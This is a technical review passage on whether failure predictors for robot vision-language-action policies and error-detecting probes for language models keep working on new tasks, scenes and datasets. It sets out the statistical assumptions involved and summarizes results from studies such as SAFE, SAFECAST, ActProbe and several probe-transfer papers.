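The owner can partly check the overlap condition by comparing unlabelled recordings from the two settings, and she can estimate density ratios by training a classifier to tell the recordings apart. She cannot check the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new home. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs do not determine how far such an assumption is from being true.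 She may also have chosen which attempts to label, for instance by skipping the boring ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a formula that corrects for selective labelling and covariate shift together, but the formula also relies on assumptions about both.

Overlap also helps less when inputs are as varied as camera images. Ben-David and colleagues note that in a realistically large domain, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so the covariate shift assumption constrains almost nothing. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

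### Assumptions that reach past the labels

Without overlap, the owner needs an assumption about how failure behaves in places she has not observed. One option is smoothness, meaning that similar situations have similar failure rates. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use it to estimate how well a new policy would do from data collected under an old one that never took some of the same actions. If μ(x) is the average outcome in situation x, which here means the failure rate, they assume

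|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L × distance(x₁, x₂).

This gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose the owner measures brightness in ten steps. The darkest condition with labels is four steps from complete darkness and has a failure rate of 10%. If the failure rate changes by at most 5 points per step, the rate in complete darkness is between 0% and 30%. If it can change by up to 20 points per step, the range is 0% to 90%. With no limit on the change, the range is 0% to 100%, the same as it would be without any labels.

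Labels from daylight can show that L is too small, if the failure rate there already changes faster than L allows, but not that L is large enough, because the camera might stop working below a certain brightness. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it, and they leave the choice of distance to people who know the subject. Distant data may also contribute little. In a simulation in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025), a method with up to 10,000 source examples did no better at a test point outside the source region than one that used target data alone.

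A stronger assumption is that failure follows a rule from a restricted class, and that the same rule applies everywhere:

P(failure | x) = f_θ(x), with the same θ in the source and the target.

For example, if the log-odds of failure are exactly a straight line in brightness, the failure rates at two daytime brightness levels determine the rate in the dark. Tian's *Lecture 3* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, estimating θ from n source labels increases the prediction loss in the target by at most order Tr(I_target × I_source⁻¹) / n. Each I is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely data from that setting determine θ. The extra loss is large if some part of θ matters at night but has little effect on daytime results.

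The daytime labels could rule out the straight line if it fit them badly, but a good fit wouldn't confirm that the line continues into the night. Khan and colleagues therefore call accurate extrapolation by a fitted model a "strong and unverifiable assumption."

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a restricted class more cautiously. They search for a simple "critic", a rival classifier that agrees with the original on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. They then assume that the truth is no worse than this critic:

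target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + a sampling term.

Across many image benchmarks, the bound almost always held, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. If brightness is among the critic's features, "the robot is right by day and wrong by night" is a very simple rule, so the bound would be close to 100%. A bound that high is not a useful prediction, but it correctly reflects what the owner doesn't know. The assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so she could confirm it for a particular shift only with labels from the target.

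For new tasks, she could instead assume that old and new tasks are independent draws from a common distribution. If she tests a finished predictor on n tasks that played no part in its training, and scores its error on each task between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

|average error on the n tasks − expected error on a new task| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

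At 95% confidence, the margin is 14 points for 100 tasks. For three withheld tasks, as in *SAFE*, it is 78 points, no matter how many times the robot attempts each one. The owner can make the assumption true by drawing her test tasks at random from a complete list of everything the robot will be asked to do, but that list cannot include tasks nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee also covers only the average over new tasks, so the predictor may still be useless for a particular task, such as watering plants.

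### Worst cases and typical cases

For any given method, the impossibility proofs construct a world where it fails. Real kitchens are not chosen to make the method fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that novelty detectors may work in practice because real data have convenient properties, or because the cases people meet are closer to the average case than to the worst.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, found evidence for a middle position in social science. Using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, they predicted the result at one site from the results at another. When they assumed covariate shift, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics respond alike everywhere, their prediction intervals missed the true result too often, so the assumption did not hold. But on a standardized scale, the hidden shift in responses was often smaller than the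 visible shift in characteristics. Intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case intervals. However, researchers at these sites were all trying to run the same experiment, and Jin and colleagues would not expect the pattern to hold if one study recruited students and another only middle-aged people.

Despite their impossibility result, Garg and colleagues also built a practical method for estimating target error. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate. The share of target examples below the same threshold is the estimated target error. The estimates were typically within a few percentage points of the true error on photographs collected slightly differently and on artistic versions of familiar objects. They were much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar subtypes. The average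 gap between estimated and true error rose from 4 to 11 points on one benchmark of living things, and from 10 to 18 on one of non-living things.

A method can even work when the assumption behind its theoretical guarantee is false. One way to estimate error is to train several models and measure how often they disagree. This estimate is provably accurate if the models are calibrated in a suitable sense. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examines two real shifts where the models are not calibrated this way. The disagreement method still ranked performance well, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, and it did better on the shift where calibration was worse.

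How well a failure predictor extrapolates is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of shift. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that anyone who relies on a method's past performance implicitly assumes that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift. They found that earlier methods for estimating accuracy without labels were good on average but usually overestimated it, and by more when the true accuracy was lower.

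## Do a robot policy's internal features reveal failure on new tasks?

A failure predictor can generalize to a new task only if some sign of failure is shared across tasks. Camera images alone are an unpromising source, since a dishwasher and a watering can look nothing alike. *SAFE* instead uses the robot policy's internal features, on the hypothesis that they look similar whenever the policy is failing, whatever the task. Predictors built on this idea work fairly well on new tasks in simulation but much less well on a real robot. Studies from 2026 suggest that some kinds of failure do look alike across tasks, but that the predictors also learn a lot that is specific to their training tasks.

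### The "failure zone"

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, which has learned to relate images to text. Engineers add a component that outputs movements and train the network on robot demonstrations of many tasks. The three models in *SAFE* produce movements differently. OpenVLA generates each movement as a short series of tokens, much as a language model generates words. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them into a chunk of upcoming movements. π0-FAST also generates a chunk, but as tokens. The robot carries out the first part of a chunk, then the policy takes in a new image and plans again.

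Each time the policy plans, its inputs pass through many layers, and each layer turns them into a new list of numbers, called features. *SAFE* uses the features of the last layer, which the network then converts into a movement. By that point, the features combine information about the scene, the instruction and what the robot is about to do.

To see whether these features differ between successful and failed runs, the researchers recorded them while π0-FAST attempted the ten simulated tasks of LIBERO-10. They then plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together. t-SNE had no information about which runs succeeded, yet features from failed runs gathered in one region regardless of task, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one run, the features stayed outside the zone while the robot was making progress and entered it when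 the robot dropped a pot. In a successful run, they never entered it.

The maps of other policies suggest a narrower explanation. On this benchmark, π0-FAST mostly fails in the same way. Its movements become unstable, and the arm swings into an odd position outside the camera's view. These failures would look alike in any task. OpenVLA more often freezes or trembles in place, and its failures form many small clusters instead of one zone. When the researchers ran π0-FAST on a real robot, the map did not clearly separate successes from failures.

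The zone may therefore reflect a common type of malfunction rather than failure in general. If the household robot freezes while holding the watering can, its features may resemble those from when it froze in front of the dishwasher. But if it smoothly waters the wrong plant, its features may not resemble those from earlier failures.

### Turning features into a score

*SAFE* tests two designs for the small network that turns the features into a failure score. The simpler one is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each step separately. If e_t stands for the features at step t, the network g turns them into one number, and the function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is the running total:

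s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

The score at step t can therefore never exceed t. Training minimizes

Σ_t (t − s_t) for a failed rollout, and Σ_t s_t for a successful one.

This pushes the score towards its maximum in failures and towards zero in successes.

The other design is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next and could, for example, register that the robot has missed the same grasp three times. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the cross-entropy:

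−Σ_t log s_t for a failed rollout, and −Σ_t log(1 − s_t) for a successful one.

Both losses apply the rollout's single label to every step. If the robot carries a plate correctly for 200 steps and then drops it, training treats all 200 good steps as signs of failure. In the MLP version, early steps count the most, since the output at step 1 is part of every later total. Training can still work because similar steps also occur in successful rollouts, where they count as signs of success.

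The researchers trained on 60% of the rollouts from the seven seen LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other 40%. They also used that 40% to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the scores on seen tasks may be slightly too high. They did not use the three withheld tasks to choose settings. A second benchmark, SimplerEnv, simulates two kinds of robot with four tasks each. For each robot, the researchers trained on three tasks and withheld one. They repeated every simulated test three times with different tasks withheld.

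LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run until time is up, so a predictor that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers cut every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one when computing the AUROC.

### New tasks in simulation and on a real robot

The table shows AUROC for both versions of the predictor.

| Policy and test | MLP, seen tasks | MLP, unseen tasks | LSTM, seen | LSTM, unseen |
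|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| π0 (a reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Average of the simulated tests | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 |

In simulation, the MLP version loses only about three points on average when the task is new. But it loses ten points for π0-FAST, the policy whose map had suggested the failure zone. OpenVLA has no single zone and shows no drop, although its score on seen tasks was already much lower. A convincing map is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a predictor will lose on new tasks. The results also depend on which tasks the researchers withhold. For π0 on unseen tasks, the MLP's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.12 across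 the three splits, so differences of a few points mean little.

These simulated tests are fairly mild, because the withheld tasks come from the same benchmark as the training tasks and use the same simulator and robot. The LIBERO policies had also been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so the tasks withheld from the predictor were probably familiar to the policies, whereas watering plants would be new to both.

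The researchers tested a real single-arm robot on 13 tasks, including pressing a button, unfolding a cloth and putting a lid on a pot. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and withheld three tasks at a time from training. AUROC fell from 0.87 on the training tasks to 0.64 on the withheld ones, and no other method they tested did better there. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too varied for failure to have a common meaning. The drop may also be partly because the policy was not fine-tuned on these tasks.

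The alarms on new tasks often came after something had gone wrong. In simulation, they followed missed grasps after which the robot carried on as if it were holding the object. In the real-robot examples, they came after the robot froze or an object slipped from its gripper. In some other failed rollouts, the people who annotated the videos saw nothing wrong until time ran out, and the researchers expect any predictor to struggle with these.

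With π0-FAST on LIBERO, by contrast, the MLP version flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so those alarms must have depended mostly on the starting scene and the instruction.

Good ranking also did not guarantee reliable alarms. When the researchers set thresholds on familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate on new tasks was higher than intended in three of five tests.

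### Altered scenes and instructions

*SAFE* changes the task between training and testing but keeps other conditions similar. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, August 2026) uses separate conditions for training the predictor, setting its threshold and using it. It keeps the design of the MLP predictor and changes its data.

In simulation, their ordinary rollouts come from LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot moves a bowl from various places onto a plate. They alter these tasks by adding irrelevant objects to the scene or rewording the instruction, for example from "pick up" to "grab". They then rerun the policy under each change and label the new rollout, because a policy that succeeded before may now fail. They test on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with a wider range of changes. On a real robot, the test conditions include clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks.

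The table shows F1 scores for detecting failure, averaged over alarm settings from strict to lenient.

| Test | Always guess failure | Ordinary rollouts only | Altered rollouts added to training and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

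Adding altered rollouts helped in all four tests. But for π0 on the real robot, every version of the predictor did worse than a rule that always predicts failure. About 58% of those rollouts failed, so the rule catches every failure and is right 58% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.73. The best version of the predictor, which used altered rollouts for training but not for setting the threshold, averaged an F1 of 0.58.

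Always guessing failure would be useless, because the robot would never finish a task, but the comparison still shows how many failures the predictor missed. At the setting that raised alarms most readily, the threshold was expected to flag about 90% of successes like those used to set it, and presumably even more of the failures. Even at that setting, no version had an F1 above 0.67. A likely explanation is that the scores fell under the new conditions while the threshold stayed the same, as in the example of the robot's eleventh task. The threshold was also based on little data, with only 14 successful rollouts for the original predictor and 23 after altered ones were added.

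Rajaprakash and colleagues also report an area under the curve, which rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation and from 0.26 to 0.38 on the real robot. These numbers are not comparable with the AUROC in *SAFE*, and values below 0.5 do not necessarily mean the predictor is worse than chance. A normal AUROC takes every threshold into account. Here the researchers vary the alarm setting, plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate at each setting, and measure the area under those points. If no setting produces a false-alarm rate above 40%, even a perfect predictor can't score more than 0.4. A predictor that always guesses failure would have a normal AUROC of 0.5, but it scores zero here because it produces only a single point.

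An increase in this area can therefore come from the thresholds alone. When the researchers changed only the calibration data for π0 in simulation, the area rose from 0.33 to 0.44, although the predictor's scores did not change. The F1 gains are easier to interpret, and they show that both training and calibration matter. On the real robot with π0, using altered rollouts in training raised F1 by 0.18, and using them in calibration raised it by 0.04.

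The researchers also tried new lighting, different table surfaces, and instructions with the passive voice or a negation. Pooling all of these generally worked less well than using only extra objects and simple rewordings. A predictor trained in simulation transferred surprisingly well to the real robot. With a threshold set on altered real rollouts, it had an average F1 of 0.52 there, compared with 0.48 for a predictor trained and calibrated only on the small set of real data.

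### From a blocked view to a shifted camera

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* trains a failure predictor under one visual change and tests it under another. The researchers covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations, to recognize the last steps before a failure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 on runs with the rectangle, but only 0.689 when the researchers shifted the image instead.

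This AUROC compares moments within failed runs rather than comparing failed runs with successful ones, so it is not comparable with the results in *SAFE* either. A third alteration, to the colours of the image, caused no failures in 100 runs, so it could not test the probe.

A cruder probe measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average of successful runs to the average of failed ones. It scored only 0.654 with the rectangle, but its score fell only slightly, to 0.635, with the shifted image. The two conditions may therefore share a weak sign of failure, while most of the better probe's advantage was specific to the rectangle.

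Even 0.689 may overestimate performance in a new situation. Training and testing used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could have learned what the late stages of these particular runs look like. The experiment did not include new starting positions, which would show how much of the score depends on this.

The probe also produced too many alarms. The researchers set its threshold so that 5% of the steps in unaltered runs would exceed it. Even on those same runs, the version with the fewest alarms averaged 3.32 separate alarms per run. Some unaltered runs fail, so some of these alarms may have been correct. But a household robot that interrupted its owner three times per task would not save her much work.

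### Finding the moment of failure

Part of the loss on new tasks may come from how predictors use their labels. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the correctly carried plate. It also uses only one label per rollout, but doesn't apply that label to every step.

Their training has two parts. The first requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin, which allows the rest of the failed rollout to look normal. The second finds the step at which the score rises most sharply, treats it as the start of the failure, and requires the average score after that step to exceed the average before it.

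Park and colleagues reran the MLP version of *SAFE* for comparison. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Policy and test | SAFE (MLP), seen tasks | SAFE (MLP), unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.823 | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.834 |
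| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.870 | 0.801 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.788 | 0.641 | 0.856 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, real robot, cube tasks | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.966 | 0.914 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen tasks | 0.784 | 0.878 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

On LIBERO-10, the new method performs almost as well on unseen tasks as on seen ones. This is the best support so far for the idea that failures share features across tasks. It also suggests that *SAFE* somewhat underestimated how much they share, because it gave every step the rollout's label. In a direct test on LIBERO-10, labeling steps this way lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 points, averaged over seen and unseen tasks.

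The results on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, are less encouraging. The new method still beats *SAFE*, but its score falls from 0.856 on familiar tasks to 0.713 on new ones, about the same drop as for *SAFE*. Better use of labels raised accuracy on both kinds of task but did not make the predictor less dependent on familiar ones.

The two real-robot results are far better than the 0.642 in *SAFE*'s own real-robot test, though the measures differ. The tasks also differ. Each of the two tests draws its seen and unseen tasks from a single suite, whereas the 13 tasks in *SAFE* range from closing doors to unfolding cloth. Failures may look alike mainly within a family of similar tasks, which would fit both sets of results.

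### Watching the movements instead

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical of internal features. It argues that these features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small predictor easily learns what the training tasks look like. Its own predictor uses the policy's planned movements instead of these features.

It computes two numbers at each step. The first is the mean squared difference between the new plan and the previous one over the period both cover, which is large when the policy keeps revising its next few movements. The second is the overall size of the planned movements, which tends to grow when the robot makes large corrections. A small network combines these numbers with the time elapsed and a numerical summary of the written instruction.

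Huang and colleagues compare AUROC using only the first quarter of each rollout, to see how well each method predicts failure early.

| Policy and test | SAFE (MLP), seen tasks | SAFE (MLP), unseen | ActProbe, seen | ActProbe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
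| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |

On seen tasks, the two methods are about equally good. On unseen tasks, the predictor that uses internal features drops by 12 points on average, and the one that uses movements drops by 2. *SAFE*'s own test found no drop for π0 on LIBERO-10. The results may differ because *SAFE* scored longer stretches of each rollout. Early in a rollout, there is often no error to detect yet, so a predictor has to rely more on what it has learned about the task. The studies also withheld different tasks, which can matter a lot when there are so few.

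Whether a movement signals failure also seems to depend on what the robot is trying to do. When Huang and colleagues withheld the written instruction from the movement-based predictor, its AUROC on coffee-making tasks was 0.628, below the 0.774 for internal features. With the correct instruction it was 0.823, and with an instruction from an unrelated kind of task it fell to 0.400, which is worse than chance. A large, sudden movement might be normal when opening a drawer but alarming when pouring coffee.

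An advantage of using movements is that they are represented similarly across policies, whereas a predictor based on internal features is tied to one policy. *SAFE* trained separate predictors for its two SimplerEnv robots because their policies had different feature spaces. Huang and colleagues trained their predictor on the GR00T policy and applied it to π0.5 without retraining. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the type of task, so it predicted failure somewhat better than chance for a policy from which it had no labels.

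A further test moved the predictor from simulation to a real humanoid robot, which attempted two new tasks, picking up a pear and picking up a milk carton. The predictor was right if it raised an alarm in a failed attempt or stayed silent in a successful one. It was right in 11 of 24 attempts, compared with 5 of 24 for *SAFE*. Tossing a coin would be right in 12 on average. These counts depend on the threshold for raising an alarm as well as on how the scores rank the attempts, so the scores may have contained more information than the alarms did, but neither predictor was reliable in this test.

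### Failures that look different

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that failures may not all share one sign. It compares two warning signs, unfamiliar internal features and disagreement between successive plans, across six real tasks. It doesn't test the hypothesis directly, because its method uses no failure labels and its main experiments don't compare seen with unseen tasks.

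The better sign depended on the task and the policy. For π0.5 on a long kitchen task, disagreement between plans identified failures with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.99 (where 1 is perfect), while unfamiliar features scored 0.62. For another policy, X-VLA, on a task with a drawer, unfamiliar features scored 0.90 and disagreement between plans scored 0.83. Plans tended to disagree when the robot made fast, jerky movements. Unfamiliar features were more useful when it repeated the same action or fell back on a default movement that did not fit the scene.

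These results favour a modest version of the hypothesis, in which some malfunctions, such as jerking or freezing, recur across tasks and leave recognizable traces in the policy's internal features. A predictor trained on failures could learn several of these traces, and would then work on a new task to the extent that the robot fails there in familiar ways.

Seligmann and colleagues also describe failures that their method can miss because both the features and the movements look normal. The robot may confidently stop too early, or ignore the instruction and do something else. Watering the wrong plant would be one such failure. Recognizing these failures requires comparing what the robot is doing with what the owner asked for.

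## Do error predictors for language models carry over to new subjects and tasks?

A language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong, much as a robot can smoothly water the wrong plant, and only checking the answer against the facts reveals the error. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error inside the model, much as *SAFE* did with robot policies. The signs they found partly carry over to new sets of similar questions, but often not at all to a different kind of task. Training the predictor on data from several sources usually helps.

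### Before or after the answer

A language model has a separate list of activations for each token of text at each layer. A linear probe, as in the OpenVLA experiment, takes the list h at one token and one layer and calculates

P(answer is wrong) = σ(w · h + b),

with the same function σ as in *SAFE*. Training on graded answers sets the weights w and the constant b. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

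A probe that reads the last token of the question can warn of an error before the model answers, so a medical assistant could look up documents or call a doctor first. But its score can't depend on the answer, so it only measures how likely the model is to get the question wrong. A probe that reads a token after the answer can also detect how well the answer fits the question. Some researchers give the model right and wrong answers from a dataset instead of using its own. This makes labelling easy, but a wrong answer written by someone else may produce different activations from one the model wrote itself.

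In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested predictions made before and after a model answered. Before the answer, they predicted from the question alone whether the model would know it. Afterward, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a score. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues improved error detection by reading the tokens that contain the exact answer. Their detectors generalized only between tasks that need similar skills, which the researchers took as evidence against a universal sign of truthfulness.

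### Fourteen collections of questions

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, measured how much accuracy an error probe loses when the questions come from a new source. Their probe reads 2,560 activations from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, just before the first token of the answer. They used 14 collections of questions. Nine are medical, from sources such as government health pages, licensing exams and patient forums, and five are reading-comprehension collections, where Gemma has to find the answer in a passage.

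The researchers took about 650 questions from each collection. A second language model graded the medical answers against reference answers, and a rule that counts shared words graded the others. Gemma got between 6% and 72% of the test questions wrong, depending on the collection. The table gives average AUROC.

| Training data for the probe | Tested on medical questions | Tested on reading comprehension |
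|---|---|---|
| The same collection | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One other collection of the same type | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other collections of the same type | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The same, with 250 random activations | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| The same, with the best choice of 250 activations | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| All collections of the other type | 0.489 | 0.500 |

On average, a probe trained on one medical collection is only slightly better than chance on another, though scores for individual pairs range from 0.38 to 0.81. Reading-comprehension probes lose almost as much but start higher, so they remain useful.

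Training on all the other collections of the same type makes up for this loss. On a new collection, the pooled probe does about as well as a probe trained on that collection's own questions. On iCliniq, a collection of online medical consultations, the pooled probe scored 0.83 and the collection's own probe 0.48. Both numbers are imprecise because only 8 of the 130 test answers were wrong. The difference is plausible, though, because a collection with few errors gives a probe little to learn from, and other collections can supply more examples of errors. Pooling also gives the probe several times as many labels, so the improvement may not come entirely from the variety of sources.

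Discarding most of the activations improved the pooled probe further. The best results came from ranking activations by how well they separated wrong from right answers in training and keeping the top 250. But 250 activations picked at random gave 81% of the improvement on medical questions and 58% on reading comprehension. The ranking rule that worked best on one type of question did slightly worse than random selection on the other.

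The main benefit therefore seems to come from making the probe smaller. A probe with 2,560 weights and at most about 2,600 training examples can easily fit quirks of its training collections. Jafar and colleagues got much of the same improvement by keeping all the activations and stopping training early.

None of this improved transfer between the two types of question, which was at chance in both directions. The topic, the presence of a passage and the grading method all change at once, so the experiment can't show which of them is responsible.

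### Joint training

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from joint training. They applied their probes to supplied answers instead of the model's own. They first trained each probe on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested it on three other datasets: science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims. For joint training, they used several datasets at once and tested on one they had left out. The table gives AUROC, and the last two columns are averages over the three new datasets.

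| Language model | TruthfulQA itself | New datasets, after training on TruthfulQA | New datasets, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
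| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

A high score on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a probe will transfer. Mistral's probe has one of the best scores on TruthfulQA but the worst on new datasets. Joint training raises the score of every model in the lower part of the table to at least 0.73, while the three GPT-2 models stay close to chance.

The GPT-2 models are small and old and weren't tuned to follow instructions, while all the others have at least a billion parameters and were tuned. Cho and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning. It also doesn't show how well these probes would detect errors in answers that a model writes itself.

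### Better labels from a single source

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) used only one training dataset and changed the labels. The dataset contained the models' own answers to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Correct answers in such data may share a superficial property, such as being short, and a probe can learn this property instead of correctness.

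To prevent this, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. They used equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong answer with "True" or "False". The added word is then right half the time for short answers, so the probe can't succeed using length alone. The table compares this method with a probe that predicts correctness directly from the end of the answer. Both probes were trained only on TriviaQA. HaluEval is a set of questions for testing hallucination, and PopQA asks about obscure people and things.

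| Language model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

Probes trained on balanced labels score lower than ordinary probes on TriviaQA for two of the three models, but higher in five of the six tests on new datasets. We would expect this if the ordinary probes relied on cues that only work in TriviaQA. However, the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Grading may partly explain the exception, Qwen on PopQA. Models often respond to PopQA's ambiguous questions by asking what the user means, and the grading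 rule counts this as an error.

Balancing doesn't completely rule out superficial cues. If correct answers tend to be short, a probe could learn to mark "True" as correct after a short answer and "False" as correct after a long one. The probes in the table are small neural networks, which can learn such combinations. A linear probe can't form the combination itself, yet one type of linear probe beat chance in all six transfer tests, with scores from 0.56 to 0.70. So at least some of the signal probably comes from the language model.

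### Transfer in one direction

Transfer can work well from one task to another but not in the reverse direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compared TriviaQA with MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They showed Gemma 3 27B each of its own answers and asked whether the answer was correct. A probe predicted the model's verdict from the activations immediately after the answer.

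A probe trained on MNLI predicted these verdicts on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.934, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on TriviaQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on MNLI.

These numbers are for predicting the model's verdicts on its own answers, and those verdicts are often wrong. Gemma judged 68% of its incorrect TriviaQA answers to be correct, so even a perfect predictor of its verdicts would miss most of its errors. Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's second attempt at a question would be correct. These probes transferred weakly in both directions, with scores of 0.55 and 0.56.

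### Why transfer fails

There are three main explanations for these failures:

- The activations may contain no sign of error that different tasks have in common.
- The probe may rely on shortcuts, meaning features that go with errors only in its training data.
- A common sign may exist, but the probe reads the activations along the wrong direction and mostly misses it.

A small calculation shows how the last two are related. Suppose a general feature of the activations is one standard deviation higher for wrong answers than for right ones, in every subject. In history, a second feature differs by two standard deviations, perhaps because it reflects how obscure the person in the question is. In law, this second feature has nothing to do with errors. Both features are independent and follow bell curves. If d lists the differences between wrong and right answers in the subject where we test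 the probe, then

AUROC = Φ(w · d / (√2 × |w|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and |w| is the length of w.

A probe that weights each feature by its difference in history has w = (1, 2) and scores 0.94 on history. In law, the differences are d = (1, 0), and the same probe scores 0.62. A probe trained on law uses only the general feature and scores 0.76 in both subjects. Transfer is better from law to history than from history to law, just as it was better from MNLI to TriviaQA than in the other direction. Training on eight subjects, each with its own strong local feature, reduces the weight on each local feature and raises the score on a ninth subject to 0.72.

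In this example, the history probe points in the wrong direction because it has learned a shortcut, so the two explanations describe the same fault. Both imply that more varied training data should help. If errors had no common sign, training on more sources would not help with a new source.

By that test, the lack of a common sign can't fully explain the poor transfer in the larger models Cho and colleagues studied, because joint training greatly improved those probes. It remains a good explanation for GPT-2. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset found a signal in its activations, but joint training did not produce a probe that worked on other datasets.

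Whether a common signal exists may depend on how developers trained the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) moved probes between three sets of factual questions and measured how much more accurate they were than always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes' advantage was 18.9 percentage points within a dataset and 15.2 on a new one. Gemma 2 2B's probes had the largest advantage within a dataset but did worse than the constant guess on new ones. Qwen3 1.7B's probes also lost their advantage on new datasets.

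Kazei suggests that the reason is Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. Since refusals counted as errors, the probes might only have detected that Llama was about to refuse. When refusals were left out, the Llama probes kept about 83% of their advantage over predictors given only the question text, but this was tested only within a dataset, not for transfer.

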